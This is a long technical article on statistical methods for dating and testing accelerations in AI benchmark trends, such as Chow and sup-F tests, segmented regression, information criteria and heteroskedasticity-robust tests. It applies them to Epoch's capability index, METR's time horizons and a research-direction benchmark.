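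The trend covers 17 leading models, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. A model could enter without beating its predecessors, as GPT-5.4 did with a multiplier of 0.21 after GPT-5.2's 0.28, so this is not strictly a frontier series. Keeping only record-setters would have biased the series towards overestimated scores. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted lines to the logarithms of the multipliers, looked for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side, and resampled the residuals from the single-line fit 3,000 times.

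| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date of largest F | 11 Dec 2025 (GPT-5.2) | 11 Dec 2025 (GPT-5.2) |
| sup-F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Bootstrap p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time before the break | 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6–54) | 14.6 months (8.4–29.8), one trend throughout |
| Doubling time since the break | 3.0 months (1.7–5.0) | |

For the compute multiplier, at most two of the 3,000 artificial series had a sup-F as large as that of the real series. A single line accounts for 82% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier, while two lines account for 96%.

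For the performance multiplier, the conclusion depends on the choice of critical value. With 17 models and four coefficients, the maximum F is 7.2. The ordinary F table gives this a p-value of 0.008, which would indicate a clear break, and it also exceeds Andrews's 5% critical value of 5.86. But in the bootstrap, series without a break produced a maximum at least that large 12% of the time, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend. The upper bound used above, 12 times the ordinary p-value, is 0.09, which is also not significant at the 5% level. The bootstrap p-value is higher than this bound, probably because the residuals are far from normal.

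A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that final results improved at a constant rate. Both maxima fall on the same release, and with 17 models the test could easily miss a moderate break. The two measures also respond differently to the same improvement. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. Once an expert's progress on a problem has nearly stopped, reaching a slightly better result can take many more hours of computing. Whether AI models suddenly became better at directing research in late 2025 therefore depends on whether one cares about the quality of the result or the computing it saves.

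Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the scan with each model's ECI score in place of its release date. If skill at directing experiments just rose with general capability, this relation would be straight even during a general acceleration. But it also broke at GPT-5.2, with a sup-F of 14.5 and a p-value of 0.003. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. A faster rise in the ECI therefore cannot explain the change by itself.

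Six of the 17 models came out over the two and a half years before GPT-5.2, and the other 11 came out from then on, in less than ten months. The recent slope is well supported, but the earlier doubling time could be anywhere from 6.6 to 54 months. That interval still does not overlap with the one for the recent doubling time.

The p-value depends on the errors being interchangeable, and there are two reasons to doubt that they are. First, the older scores are less certain. The interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.02 to 0.23, a factor of more than ten, while the one for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, a factor of about four. Second, the errors of neighbouring models may be linked. No single reference can measure both GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with whichever of three references was closest to it in time, then converted everything to the expert scale. An error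 in a conversion would shift a whole group of consecutive models together, which could look like a jump. The sup-F of 26.5 is large enough to leave a wide margin for such problems, but the exact p-value shouldn't be taken literally.

### Would slightly different data give the same break?

A second bootstrap accounts for noise in the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the eight problems, and then the runs on each problem, 1,000 times. Each time, they recalculated every model's multiplier and searched for the break again. The 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months comes from these samples, so it accounts for uncertainty about the break date. Fixing the date at 11 December 2025 would narrow the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

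They then changed one choice at a time, including which references they used and which models they left out. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months, compared with 2.7 in the main analysis. In all but one variant, at least 91% of the draws had a largest F above the 5% critical value. The exception left out the two newest models; 82% of its draws did, and its median doubling time was 3.0 months. This check is the most useful for a claim about recent acceleration, because the newest models are at the end of the line and influence its slope most. The break depends on those two models to some extent but doesn't disappear without them.

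Another variant removed any jump by requiring the two lines to meet. Its doubling time was 2.5 months, the shortest of all. So the faster trend doesn't depend on allowing a jump at GPT-5.2, whose multiplier was more than double that of Opus 4.5 from a few weeks earlier. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the attempts short, the recent doubling time became longer, but it stayed within the original interval for any limit of ten hours or more.

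None of these checks can show that the trend will last, and Jaffe and Sherburn call their use of it in timeline forecasts a naive extrapolation. The checks also all reuse the same eight problems. Eight is a small number to resample from, and a different set of research problems could shift every score.

### How precisely can the date be known?

The estimated break date is the date with the largest F and, equivalently, the smallest RSS. The estimate is always a single day, even when several other dates fit almost as well. In TasteVal, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the 1,000 draws, at GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and at Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5 in most of the rest. These results suggest a break around the end of 2025 or early 2026, but they fall well short of showing that GPT-5.2 in particular changed the trend.

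Econometricians have formal methods for this. The best known is an interval that Jushan Bai published in 1997. When the errors have equal variance, it extends on either side of the estimated date by

c × (error variance) / (average squared gap between the two lines)

observations, with c = 11.0 for 95% confidence. Noisy data or a small change make it wider. For the February 2024 break in Epoch's frontier, the error variance is 6.7 and the average squared gap about 200, so the interval extends by 0.4 of a model on either side. This is absurdly precise for a date that moves by three models when the four oldest scores are left out. The formula relies on an approximation for long series, and Casini and Perron report that the approximation is poor for a change in a linear trend. Even without a trend, the intervals contain the true date less often than they should when the break is small.

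Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed an alternative in 2007. For each candidate date, the analyst fits the two lines and tests whether any instability is left in the residuals on either side. The confidence set is all the dates that pass. It contains the true date about as often as intended, but it can be very wide. For US output growth, Hansen gets a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982 with Bai's method. With Elliott and Müller's method, he gets a set from 1981 to 2011, which excludes his estimated date, late 1980. According to Casini and Perron, Elliott and Müller's set can cover the whole sample even when the break is very large, and no existing method combines reliable coverage with a reasonable length for breaks of every size. Hansen suggests calculating both it and Bai's interval. With 17 models, it is more informative to show how F varies across the dates and how often each date is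 selected in resampled data, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

### More than one break

A trend can change more than once. Bai and Pierre Perron (1998, 2003) extended the method to several breaks by choosing all the dates together to minimize the total RSS. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical in a long series, so their algorithm fits each possible segment once, at most n(n + 1)/2 segments for n observations, and then looks for the best combination. A simpler approach finds one break, splits the series there, and tests each part again. Hansen recommends a version of this approach to forecasters who need only the most recent break.

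The one-at-a-time approach can fail for benchmark trends. Casini and Perron note that when a linear trend has several breaks, the first estimated date may fall between the true ones. In many other regressions, the first date is a good estimate of one of the true break dates even when there are others.

Searching for breaks one at a time seems to miss the best pair on Epoch's frontier. With at least three models in each segment, two breaks can be placed in 45 ways, and the best pair starts new lines at GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. The best single break, in February 2024, isn't in that pair, so an analyst who found it first and kept it would never find the best two.

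The pair of break dates reduces the RSS from 87.0 to 26.9, but this proves little, because a good fit is easy to get when six coefficients and two dates, chosen from 45 possible pairs, are used to fit only 17 scores. The three fitted lines rise by 45, 1.7 and 14 points a year, and the first slope is estimated from only the four oldest models, which is too few to conclude that AI progress ran at 45 points a year in early 2022. Most benchmark series are no longer than this one, so a second break is rarely worth claiming unless each segment has enough well-measured models to establish its slope.

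## Fitting and dating a change of slope with segmented regression

The best pair of separate lines through Epoch's frontier has a 14-point drop between them, which no frontier series can have. Segmented regression rules out such fits by making the two pieces meet. It fits a kink and estimates the break date together with the slopes:

y = a + bt + d·max(0, t − τ) + error

This is the earlier formula without the jump. Again, a is the level at the start, b is the slope before the break, and τ is the break date. The term max(0, t − τ), which statisticians call a hinge, is 0 up to the break and then grows by 1 a year, so the slope after the break is b + d. If d is 7, a model released two years after the break should score 14 points more than the old line predicts.

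Once an analyst fixes the break date τ, an ordinary regression estimates the other three parameters. Estimating τ is harder because it is inside the hinge term, so no formula gives its best value directly. Analysts either try many dates or start from a guess and improve it.

### Trying every date

In a grid search, the analyst fits the regression at each of many candidate dates and keeps the one with the smallest RSS. Epoch AI did this for its 17 frontier models, trying 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. The two pieces account for 96.5% of the variation in the scores, compared with 94.1% for a single line.

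Epoch's first version fitted the second piece separately and then shifted it up or down to meet the first. A reader pointed out that this makes the second piece fit worse than it could, so Epoch switched to fitting both pieces at once. The correction moved the break, originally dated 9 April, by one day and changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year.

The grid also shows how well other dates fit. The table gives new calculations from Epoch's published scores.

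| Break date | RSS | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 236.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | 216.1 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 Jul 2023 | 190.4 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 Jan 2024 | 150.9 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 Apr 2024 | 138.2 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 Jul 2024 | 145.4 | 8.7 | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | 158.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 Jan 2025 | 182.8 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 1.9 |

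The RSS changes little as the break date moves from January to July 2024, so the 17 scores provide little basis for choosing among these dates. The ratio of the slopes also changes little for break dates between mid-2023 and the start of 2025, so an error of half a year in the date barely affects the estimated speed-up.

### Improving a guess

*segmented* (Muggeo, 2008) describes a faster method than a grid search, implemented in the R package of the same name. Muggeo notes that a grid search becomes slow when there are several breaks, and that the standard errors of the slopes are too small if the analyst treats the best date as known in advance.

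His method starts from a guess at the break date. At each step it fits a regression that allows both a jump c and a change of slope d at the current guess, then updates the guess:

new τ = old τ − c/d

This is the date at which the two fitted lines would cross. When the jump is almost zero, the lines already meet at the current date and the procedure stops. The standard error of the break date is the standard error of the jump in the last regression, divided by the size of d. A small change of slope therefore makes the date imprecise. Muggeo's example is the risk of Down syndrome by the mother's age, where the method found a bend at 31.1 years after five steps, with a standard error of 0.7.

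The basic method fails on Epoch's frontier. With the September 2024 split, the fit has a jump of 4.7 points and a change of slope of 5.2 points a year, so the next guess is 0.9 years earlier, in October 2023. A split there leaves five models on the early side, and the fit has a jump of −14.6 points and a change of slope of only 1.4 points a year. That puts the next guess more than ten years later, in 2034. Starting from Epoch's own date of 8 April gives guesses of July 2024, October 2023 and then 2034 again.

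Muggeo warns that the method can miss the best fit or alternate between two values. He suggests taking smaller steps and starting from several dates. With 17 models, a grid search takes no noticeable time and cannot place the break outside the range of the data, so there is little reason to use anything else.

### If there is no break, there is no date

When d is 0, the hinge term drops out of the equation and every τ gives the same straight line. The search still returns the date where the noise looks most like a bend. According to Muggeo, ordinary tests of d at that date produce false positives at three to five times their nominal error rate.

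For Epoch's frontier, the fall in the RSS from 236.8 to 138.2 gives

F = (236.8 − 138.2) / (138.2 / 14) = 10.0

If the break date had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be 0.007. The evidence is weaker after accounting for the search over possible dates, and there are two established ways to account for it when testing for a change of slope.

The first is a formula that the statistician Robert Davies published in 1987. The analyst calculates the t statistic for d at several dates, in order, and notes the largest value, M. The analyst also adds up the absolute changes from each date to the next, which gives V. An upper bound on the p-value for an acceleration is then approximately

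p = Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2) / √(8π)

where Φ(−M) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −M. That first term is the ordinary p-value for a single date. The second is the price of searching, and it grows with V because a statistic that moves around a lot has more chances to reach a high value somewhere. For a test of any change of slope, up or down, one uses the largest absolute value and doubles the result.

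At the 12 release dates scanned earlier, the t statistic for the kink rises from −0.8 at GPT-3.5 to 3.2 at GPT-4 Turbo and then falls to 0.9 at GPT-5, so V is 6.2. The two-sided bound is 0.018. However, Davies's formula treats each t statistic as normally distributed, and with 17 models large values are more common than that. Replacing every t by the normal value that has the same tail probability raises the bound to about 0.06. The evidence for a kink is therefore close to the usual 5% threshold, and which side it falls on depends on the approximation. (An F of 10.0 is also above the critical value of 8.68 for a kink found by searching, but that value is for long series.)

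The second way needs no such approximation. Cancer researchers use segmented regression, which they call joinpoint regression, to find changes in incidence and death rates. Kim, Fay and Feuer introduced its standard test in 2000, and the US National Cancer Institute's *Permutation Test Details* explains it step by step. The test works like the bootstrap for the sup-F, with a new search for the break date in every artificial series. Its statistic is the RSS of the model with fewer breaks divided by the RSS of the model with more, which is 1.71 for one line against one kink on Epoch's frontier. The analyst makes each artificial series by shuffling the residuals, so each residual appears exactly once, whereas the bootstrap may repeat some and omit others. To choose the number of breaks, Kim and colleagues repeatedly test a model with fewer breaks against one with more, using a stricter threshold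 for each test to keep the overall error rate at 5%. They also extended the method to errors that have unequal variance or depend on each other.

The National Cancer Institute has also used an older significance test for slopes, from a 1980 paper on grid search by P. M. Lerman, but it advises caution with that test when there are few observations. Researchers have studied how the permutation test behaves in smaller samples, so it is the better default for a benchmark series. Like the bootstrap, the permutation test assumes interchangeable errors, which is doubtful when the interval for GPT-3.5 is about four times as wide as the one for GPT-5 Pro.

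### Comparing models by AIC and BIC

Epoch didn't test for the break with a p-value. It compared the two models by AIC and BIC, two scores that combine how well a model fits with how many parameters it has. Lower is better. For a regression with normal errors they are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where n is the number of observations and k the number of parameters. The first term falls as the fit improves. The second is a penalty, since extra parameters always reduce the RSS. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how badly a model would predict new data from the same source. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates how probable the data are under each model. With 17 observations, ln(n) is 2.8, so a parameter costs more under BIC.

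Epoch counted two parameters for the line and four for the kink, including the break date:

| | One line | Kink | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 5.2 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 3.4 |

Epoch reports an evidence ratio of 13.5 from AIC and a Bayes factor of 5.7 from BIC, each calculated by raising e to half the difference between the two models' scores. The Bayes factor is the amount by which to multiply the odds someone gave a break before seeing the data, not the odds that there was a break. Someone who thought a break was as likely as not would end up at 5.7 to 1 in favour, and someone who started at 3 to 1 against would end up at about 2 to 1 in favour.

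AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when there are few observations per parameter. The usual correction, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), which is 0.9 for the line and 3.3 for the kink. This cuts the margin from 5.2 to 2.7 and the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4. Statisticians usually also count the error variance as a parameter. This leaves the AIC margin unchanged, because it adds the same amount to both models, but reduces the AICc margin to 1.6.

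One can also ask how large F must be before the kink gets the better score. In a series of 17 models the thresholds are:

| Criterion | Penalty for the two extra parameters | F needed | Margin for Epoch's kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| BIC | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| AICc, Epoch's count | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| AICc, counting the variance | 7.6 | 7.9 | 1.6 |

The AIC threshold of 3.7 is below 4.60, the 5% critical value for a date fixed in advance, so a lower AIC is very weak evidence for a break whose date came from a search. Epoch's F of 10.0 is above every threshold in the table, so the kink is preferred under all of these criteria, though the strength of that preference depends on which one is used.

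Epoch also drew 2,000 new samples of 17 from the frontier models, allowing repeats. The kink had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. These shares indicate whether the preference for the kink depends on a few particular models, but one minus the share is not a p-value, because the shares don't measure how often a series without a break would produce the same preference. Each sample contains only about 11 different models on average, and AIC and BIC treat the repeats as additional evidence.

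### How much should a break date cost?

Epoch counts the break date τ as an ordinary parameter, which adds 2 to the AIC penalty. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025) derived the penalty from the definition of AIC in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* and found that 2 is correct when the lines must meet at the break. If they don't have to meet, the break date adds 6.

The difference arises because moving a kink by a few weeks changes the line only slightly, while moving a jump past one more model can change that model's fitted value by several points. The date of a kink therefore behaves like a slope or level parameter. With a jump, the search picks the date that best fits the noise in the neighbouring models' results, so the fit looks better than it will on new data. The penalty of 6 corrects for this when the jump is small enough to be in doubt. *Information criteria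 for detecting change-points in the Cox proportional hazards model* (2022) argues that such small jumps are the case that matters, because a large jump would dominate the score whatever the penalty.

Epoch's count therefore matches the theory for a kink, but the two separate lines at February 2024 need the higher penalty. Their RSS of 87.0 gives an AIC of 41.8 with the penalty of 6, and 37.8 with a penalty of 2. Even 41.8 is better than the kink's 43.6, although the two-line fit includes the impossible 14-point drop. The AIC can thus favour a model that one can reject from knowing how the series was built.

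This theory doesn't cover whether a break exists at all. Nakajima and Ninomiya assume that every break in the model is real, but if there is no break, the break date has no meaning. *The development of an information criterion for Change-Point Analysis* (2015) says that AIC fails catastrophically in this case, and finds that BIC can give either too many or too few breaks. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), which studies series that jump between constant levels, reports that AIC often finds far too many changes. None of these works gives a penalty for choosing between a straight line and a kinked one with 17 observations.

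Nakajima and Ninomiya compared the two criteria in simulations, though with 100 to 300 observations. In one case, the true trend was flat for the first half of the series and then rose by a total of 1.25 standard deviations of the error. With 100 observations, AIC chose at least one kink in 57% of the series, and BIC did so in 16%. With 300 observations and a larger change, both nearly always found the kink, but AIC also added false kinks in 17% of the series, compared with 0.3% for BIC. BIC is therefore the better choice for an analyst who wants to avoid announcing false accelerations, though it is more likely to miss small real ones.

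### How uncertain is April 2024?

Epoch calculated its intervals by resampling the full list of 149 models, then rebuilding the frontier and refitting the kink each time. The intervals below contain the middle 90% of the results.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
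| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch's interval for the date is 17 months wide. Another method compares the residual sum of squares (RSS) at each candidate date and keeps every date that doesn't fit significantly worse than the best one. With four parameters and 17 models, the 90% limit is an RSS of 138.2 × (1 + 3.14/13) = 171.5. The dates with an RSS below this limit run from late September 2023 to mid-November 2024. This interval is somewhat narrower than Epoch's and ends three months later, but it assumes normal errors with equal variance, so neither is clearly better.

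The release of o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, falls outside Epoch's interval but inside the other.

The four models from before 2023 also affect the break date and the ratio of the slopes. Without them, GPT-4 is the only model before the bend. A line through that one point can meet the later line at any date between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus's in February 2024, so all these dates give the same RSS, 26.4. Most of them would require the frontier to have fallen before the break. If it cannot fall, the break is in February 2024, with a slope of at most 1.3 points a year before it and 16.0 after it. Epoch's recent slope barely changes, but the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one rises from about 2 to at least 12. The claim that progress since 2024 has run at about 15 points a year is therefore much better supported than the claim that the rate doubled.

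### Two dates for METR's series

Epoch fitted the same kind of kink to METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, six months later than in the ECI. An independent analysis of METR's record-setting models placed the kink in early 2024. It used BIC to compare one line with two pieces, and repeated the comparison thousands of times with a random 20% of the points deleted.

Such a disagreement doesn't require a mistake by anyone. METR's figures as Epoch reproduces them contain 15 models that set a record when they came out, from GPT-2 in November 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A new fit to the logarithms of their horizons gives these results:

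| Models | Best break date | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | October 2024 | 200 days | 140 days | 1.4 |
| Without GPT-2 and GPT-3 | April 2024 | 350 days | 140 days | 2.5 |

The first row reproduces Epoch's break date and its 40% figure. Leaving out two models from 2019 and 2020 moves the break six months earlier and raises the doubling time before it from 200 to 350 days, even though both models came out more than three years before either break date. Including them makes the early line steeper, so recent models stay close to it for longer and the break comes later. As with the ECI, the pace after the break is the same in both fits.

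Even with all 15 models, the same RSS method gives a 90% interval from February 2024 to May 2025, which includes the October date, the early-2024 date and the April break in the ECI. The three estimates are therefore equally compatible with one common break and with breaks at different times.

The size of a speed-up can also depend on a break date that the analyst sets by hand, so the two should be quoted together. For a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated its own version of the ECI from internal and public benchmarks. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, with the break set at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report, gives factors from 1.86 to 4.3 for the break dates that Anthropic tried.

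### Matching the date to a cause

Taken at face value, a break date of 8 April 2024 would count against reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration in the ECI, because three non-reasoning models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) set records after that date and before the release of o1-preview. The October 2024 date from METR's series fits the reasoning-model explanation almost perfectly. Someone using only the point estimates could argue for either conclusion by choosing the series.

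The intervals support neither argument, because each covers more than a year in which developers changed many things. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three changes that came within the same few months: models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and they let models use more computing power to answer each question. In that later analysis, Epoch AI found that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for three of four measures. This is better evidence for a link with reasoning than a break date is, because it compares kinds of models instead of periods. It still cannot separate reasoning from the other two changes, since the same models had all three.

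Even a precise break date would be the date of a model release. A new training method affects the frontier only when a developer releases a model that uses it, which can be months after the method is developed. To attribute a break to a cause, an analyst should first check that the cause, allowing for this delay, falls inside the interval for the break date, and then list the other possible causes that do too. For the 2024 acceleration, there are too many for the date alone to identify the cause.

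## Unequal and dependent errors

Most of the tests described so far assume that every score has the same error variance and that one model's error is unrelated to the next one's. Benchmark results violate both assumptions. Unequal variances can make a Chow test reject far too often or almost never, depending on which side of the break is noisier. Several methods partly correct for unequal variances, but dependence between errors is harder to deal with in a short series.

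### How unequal the errors are

In Epoch AI's frontier series, the published intervals range in width from 33 points for Megatron-Turing NLG to 4 for o1. The median width is 17.9 points for the nine models before September 2024 and 5.2 for the later ones. If interval width is proportional to the typical error, the error variance is about 12 times as large for the early models as for the later ones. The residual variances of the two fitted lines, which don't depend on the intervals, give a similar ratio of about 10 (17.6 to 1.7).

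Early models have wide intervals because they were tested on few of the benchmarks. Epoch relaxed its usual minimum of four benchmark scores per model to extend the series back to 2021, although every model on the frontier still had at least four.

METR's time horizons are least certain for the most recent models. In the figures that Epoch reproduces, the top of the interval is about four times the bottom for GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval runs from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, so the top is 11 times the bottom. In a test for a recent break in METR's series, the noisiest scores may therefore come after the break, whereas in the 2024 test on the ECI they come before it.

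### What pooling does to the Chow test

The Chow test estimates a single error variance from the models on both sides of the proposed break. The side with more models influences this estimate more, but the slope is usually less certain on the side with fewer models or with models released closer together. If that side is also noisier, the pooled variance understates the slope's uncertainty and the test rejects too often, whereas if it is less noisy, the test rejects too rarely.

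Toyoda (1974), in *Use of the Chow Test under Heteroscedasticity*, approximated the size of this effect. He found that even moderately unequal variances matter when both samples are small, but that the test is reliable if one sample is very large. The second finding is hard to accept as a general rule, because when a long, low-variance segment is compared with a short, high-variance one, the pooled variance is close to that of the long segment and far too small for the short one. Schmidt and Sickles (1977), in *Some Further Evidence on the Use of the Chow Test under Heteroskedasticity*, replaced the approximation with exact calculations. Tansel (1987), in *Testing for Structural Change under Heteroscedasticity*, reports that the two studies showed the true rejection rate to be somewhat above the nominal one when the samples are equal in size and the variances differ greatly. With samples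 of unequal size, it can be far too high or far too low.

The exact rate depends on the dates in the series. Giles and Lieberman (1991), in *Bounds on the Effect of Heteroscedasticity on the Chow Test*, calculated limits that hold for any dates, and report that Schmidt and Sickles's exact rates all fall within these limits. The table gives the upper limits for a regression with two coefficients and a nominal rate of 5%.

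| Observations on the two sides | Noisier side | Variance ratio 10 | Variance ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | either | 26% | 32% |
| 25 and 25 | either | 21% | 25% |
| 20 and 30 | the 20 | 29% | 35% |
| 20 and 30 | the 30 | 16% | 18% |
| 40 and 10 | the 10 | 51% | 66% |
| 40 and 10 | the 40 | 9% | 10% |

The lower limits are all close to zero, so the bounds are conclusive only when F is very small or very large. Giles and Lieberman tested whether the relation between British unemployment and job vacancies changed in 1966 and got an F of 76. No critical value in their table for samples of that size exceeds 15, so unequal variances cannot explain this result. For two samples of ten and a variance ratio of ten, the correct critical value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 9.9. The F of 5.1 at September 2024, from samples of nine and eight models, falls well inside that range.

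The next table narrows this down by using the actual release dates. It gives new, approximate calculations of how often each test would reject at the 5% level if there were no break in September 2024.

| Error variance before and after | Test of the slope alone | Joint Chow test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| 17.6 and 1.7, as estimated | 0.4% | 5–6% |
| 1.7 and 17.6, reversed | 15% | 10% |

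The joint test is nearly correct at this date, so its p-value of 0.023 needs little adjustment for unequal variances. The slope test, however, almost never rejects, so its nonsignificant result is only weak evidence that the trend did not accelerate.

Other candidate break dates have the opposite problem. At February 2024, where F was largest, the five earlier models have an error variance of 20, compared with 2.6 for the 12 later ones. With those variances, the joint test would reject in nearly one in five series without a break. Accounting for this raises the p-value for an F of 11.2 at that date from 0.0015 to roughly 0.03, before any correction for searching 12 dates. The sup-F from all 17 models is therefore much weaker evidence of a break than it seemed.

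The search that leaves out the four models from before 2023 gives a more reliable result. Its largest F, 46.5, is for a split with four of the remaining models before the break and nine after it. The error variance is about 0.5 before the break and 1.5 after it, so pooling the variances would, if anything, make the test reject too rarely.

*Another Look at Chow's Test* (2004) found in simulations that the ordinary F test works well when the two samples are equal in size and have the same form of moderate heteroskedasticity. A search over break dates can't rely on equal sample sizes, because it also has to test dates near the ends of the series. *Testing for Heteroskedasticity and Predictive Failure in Linear Regression Models* (Godfrey, 2008) argues that Chow's predictive test, which is used when a new segment is too short for its own line, has to assume equal variances because the standard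 robust methods don't cover it.

### The September 2024 split with separate variances

A Welch-type test gives each side its own error variance. The variance of the change in slope is then

s₁²/S₁ + s₂²/S₂

where s² is the error variance on one side and S is the sum of squared distances of its release dates from their average. The earlier models span two and a half years, so S₁ is 10.27. The later ones span 14 months, so S₂ is only 1.11, and the later slope is much more sensitive to errors in the scores.

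| | Contribution of earlier slope | Contribution of later slope | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled variance (10.2 on both sides) | 1.0 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Separate variances (17.6 and 1.7) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The estimated change is 5.25 points a year in both cases, but the t-statistic rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Pooling had multiplied the variance of the later slope by six.

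The degrees of freedom also have to allow for two estimated variances. The usual approximation, with a and b for the two contributions, is

(a + b)² / [a²/(n₁ − 2) + b²/(n₂ − 2)]

Here it gives 13.0 degrees of freedom, which happens to match the pooled test, so the critical value is still 2.16. The change in slope has a p-value of 0.012 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 9.1 points a year. The jump is still not statistically significant (t = 1.8, p = 0.10).

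An analyst who chose September 2024 in advance could therefore report a significant acceleration without assuming that the two lines meet. However, the test assumes a constant variance on each side of the break, and the published intervals narrow gradually instead of all at once in September. Some of the early scatter may also come from fitting a straight line to a curved trend, which no variance estimate can correct.

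### Robust standard errors and weights

Robust standard errors don't require a constant variance even within one side. The simplest version, HC0, uses each model's own squared residual e² as the estimate of its error variance, so the variance of a slope is

Σ(t − t̄)²e² / S²

In short series this estimate is usually too small, because the most influential observations pull the fitted line towards them, which shrinks their residuals. HC3 corrects for this by dividing each residual by 1 − h, where h is the leverage, which measures how strongly the fitted value depends on that observation's own score. The leverage of o1-mini, the earliest model on the later side, is 0.52, so HC3 roughly doubles its residual. Long and Ervin (1998) compared versions of these standard errors in simulations and argued for HC3.

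Another option is to weight the models by how precisely their scores are known. A reasonable variance for each model is

(published standard error)² + τ²

where τ² is the variance between models, meaning how far their true capabilities scatter around the trend. Each model's weight is one divided by this total. Without τ², a precisely measured model could dominate the fit even if it was unusually good or bad for its date.

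In Epoch's series, the estimate of τ² is zero because the scores scatter no more than expected from the published intervals alone. The model o1 then gets 72 times the weight of Megatron-Turing NLG. GPT-5 has no interval, so it would get infinite weight, and both the line and its standard error would be meaningless. The calculation below therefore uses GPT-5 Pro's interval for GPT-5 and treats all the published intervals as 90% intervals.

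| Method | Change of slope | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled variance | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| Separate variances | 5.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| HC0 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | below 0.01 |
| HC3 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| Weighting by published error | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.04 |

The estimated acceleration is nearly the same under every method, but the strength of the evidence varies. HC0 is the least trustworthy method in the table for a series this short. HC3 is safer, although it still estimates 17 variances from 17 residuals. The p-value for the weighted fit is calculated as if the published errors were exactly right, and it would be slightly above 0.05 with a t distribution on 13 degrees of freedom. A fair summary is a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 for a break date fixed in advance.

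Some intervals are also lopsided, which a single standard error can't represent. Gopher's interval extends 22 points below its score but only 6 above it, and the intervals for GLaM and GPT-3.5 have a similar shape. If the true capabilities of Gopher and GLaM were far below their scores, the early trend would be steeper and the acceleration smaller.

### Wald tests and the wild bootstrap

In 1979, P. A. Watt proposed a joint test with separate variances before and after the break. Its Wald statistic, W, measures how far the jump and the change of slope together are from zero, given the uncertainty on each side. For September 2024, W is 9.3. In a long series, W would follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.01. Dividing W by two and treating the result as an F statistic with 2 and 13 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.03.

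The chi-squared p-value is too small for short series. Namba (2017), in *Bootstrap Test for a Structural Break under Possible Heteroscedasticity*, simulated series that had no break, with 10 observations on one side of the tested date and 50 on the other. At a nominal 5% level, the test using the chi-squared critical value wrongly found a break in 7.5% to 10.6% of them, depending on the ratio of the variances, and in 9.3% when the variances were equal. Exact tests exist, but Tansel describes one, by W. A. Jayatissa, as hard to compute and low in power, and its result depends on the analyst's arbitrary choices.

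Namba bootstraps W. The analyst fits a line to each side, enlarges the residuals slightly because fitting shrinks them, and draws new errors for each side only from that side's residuals. Refitting the lines to these errors gives a value of W for a series with no break. The analyst repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of these values that exceed the W from the original data. This method rejected the hypothesis of no break in 4.2% to 5.4% of the series with 10 and 50 observations.

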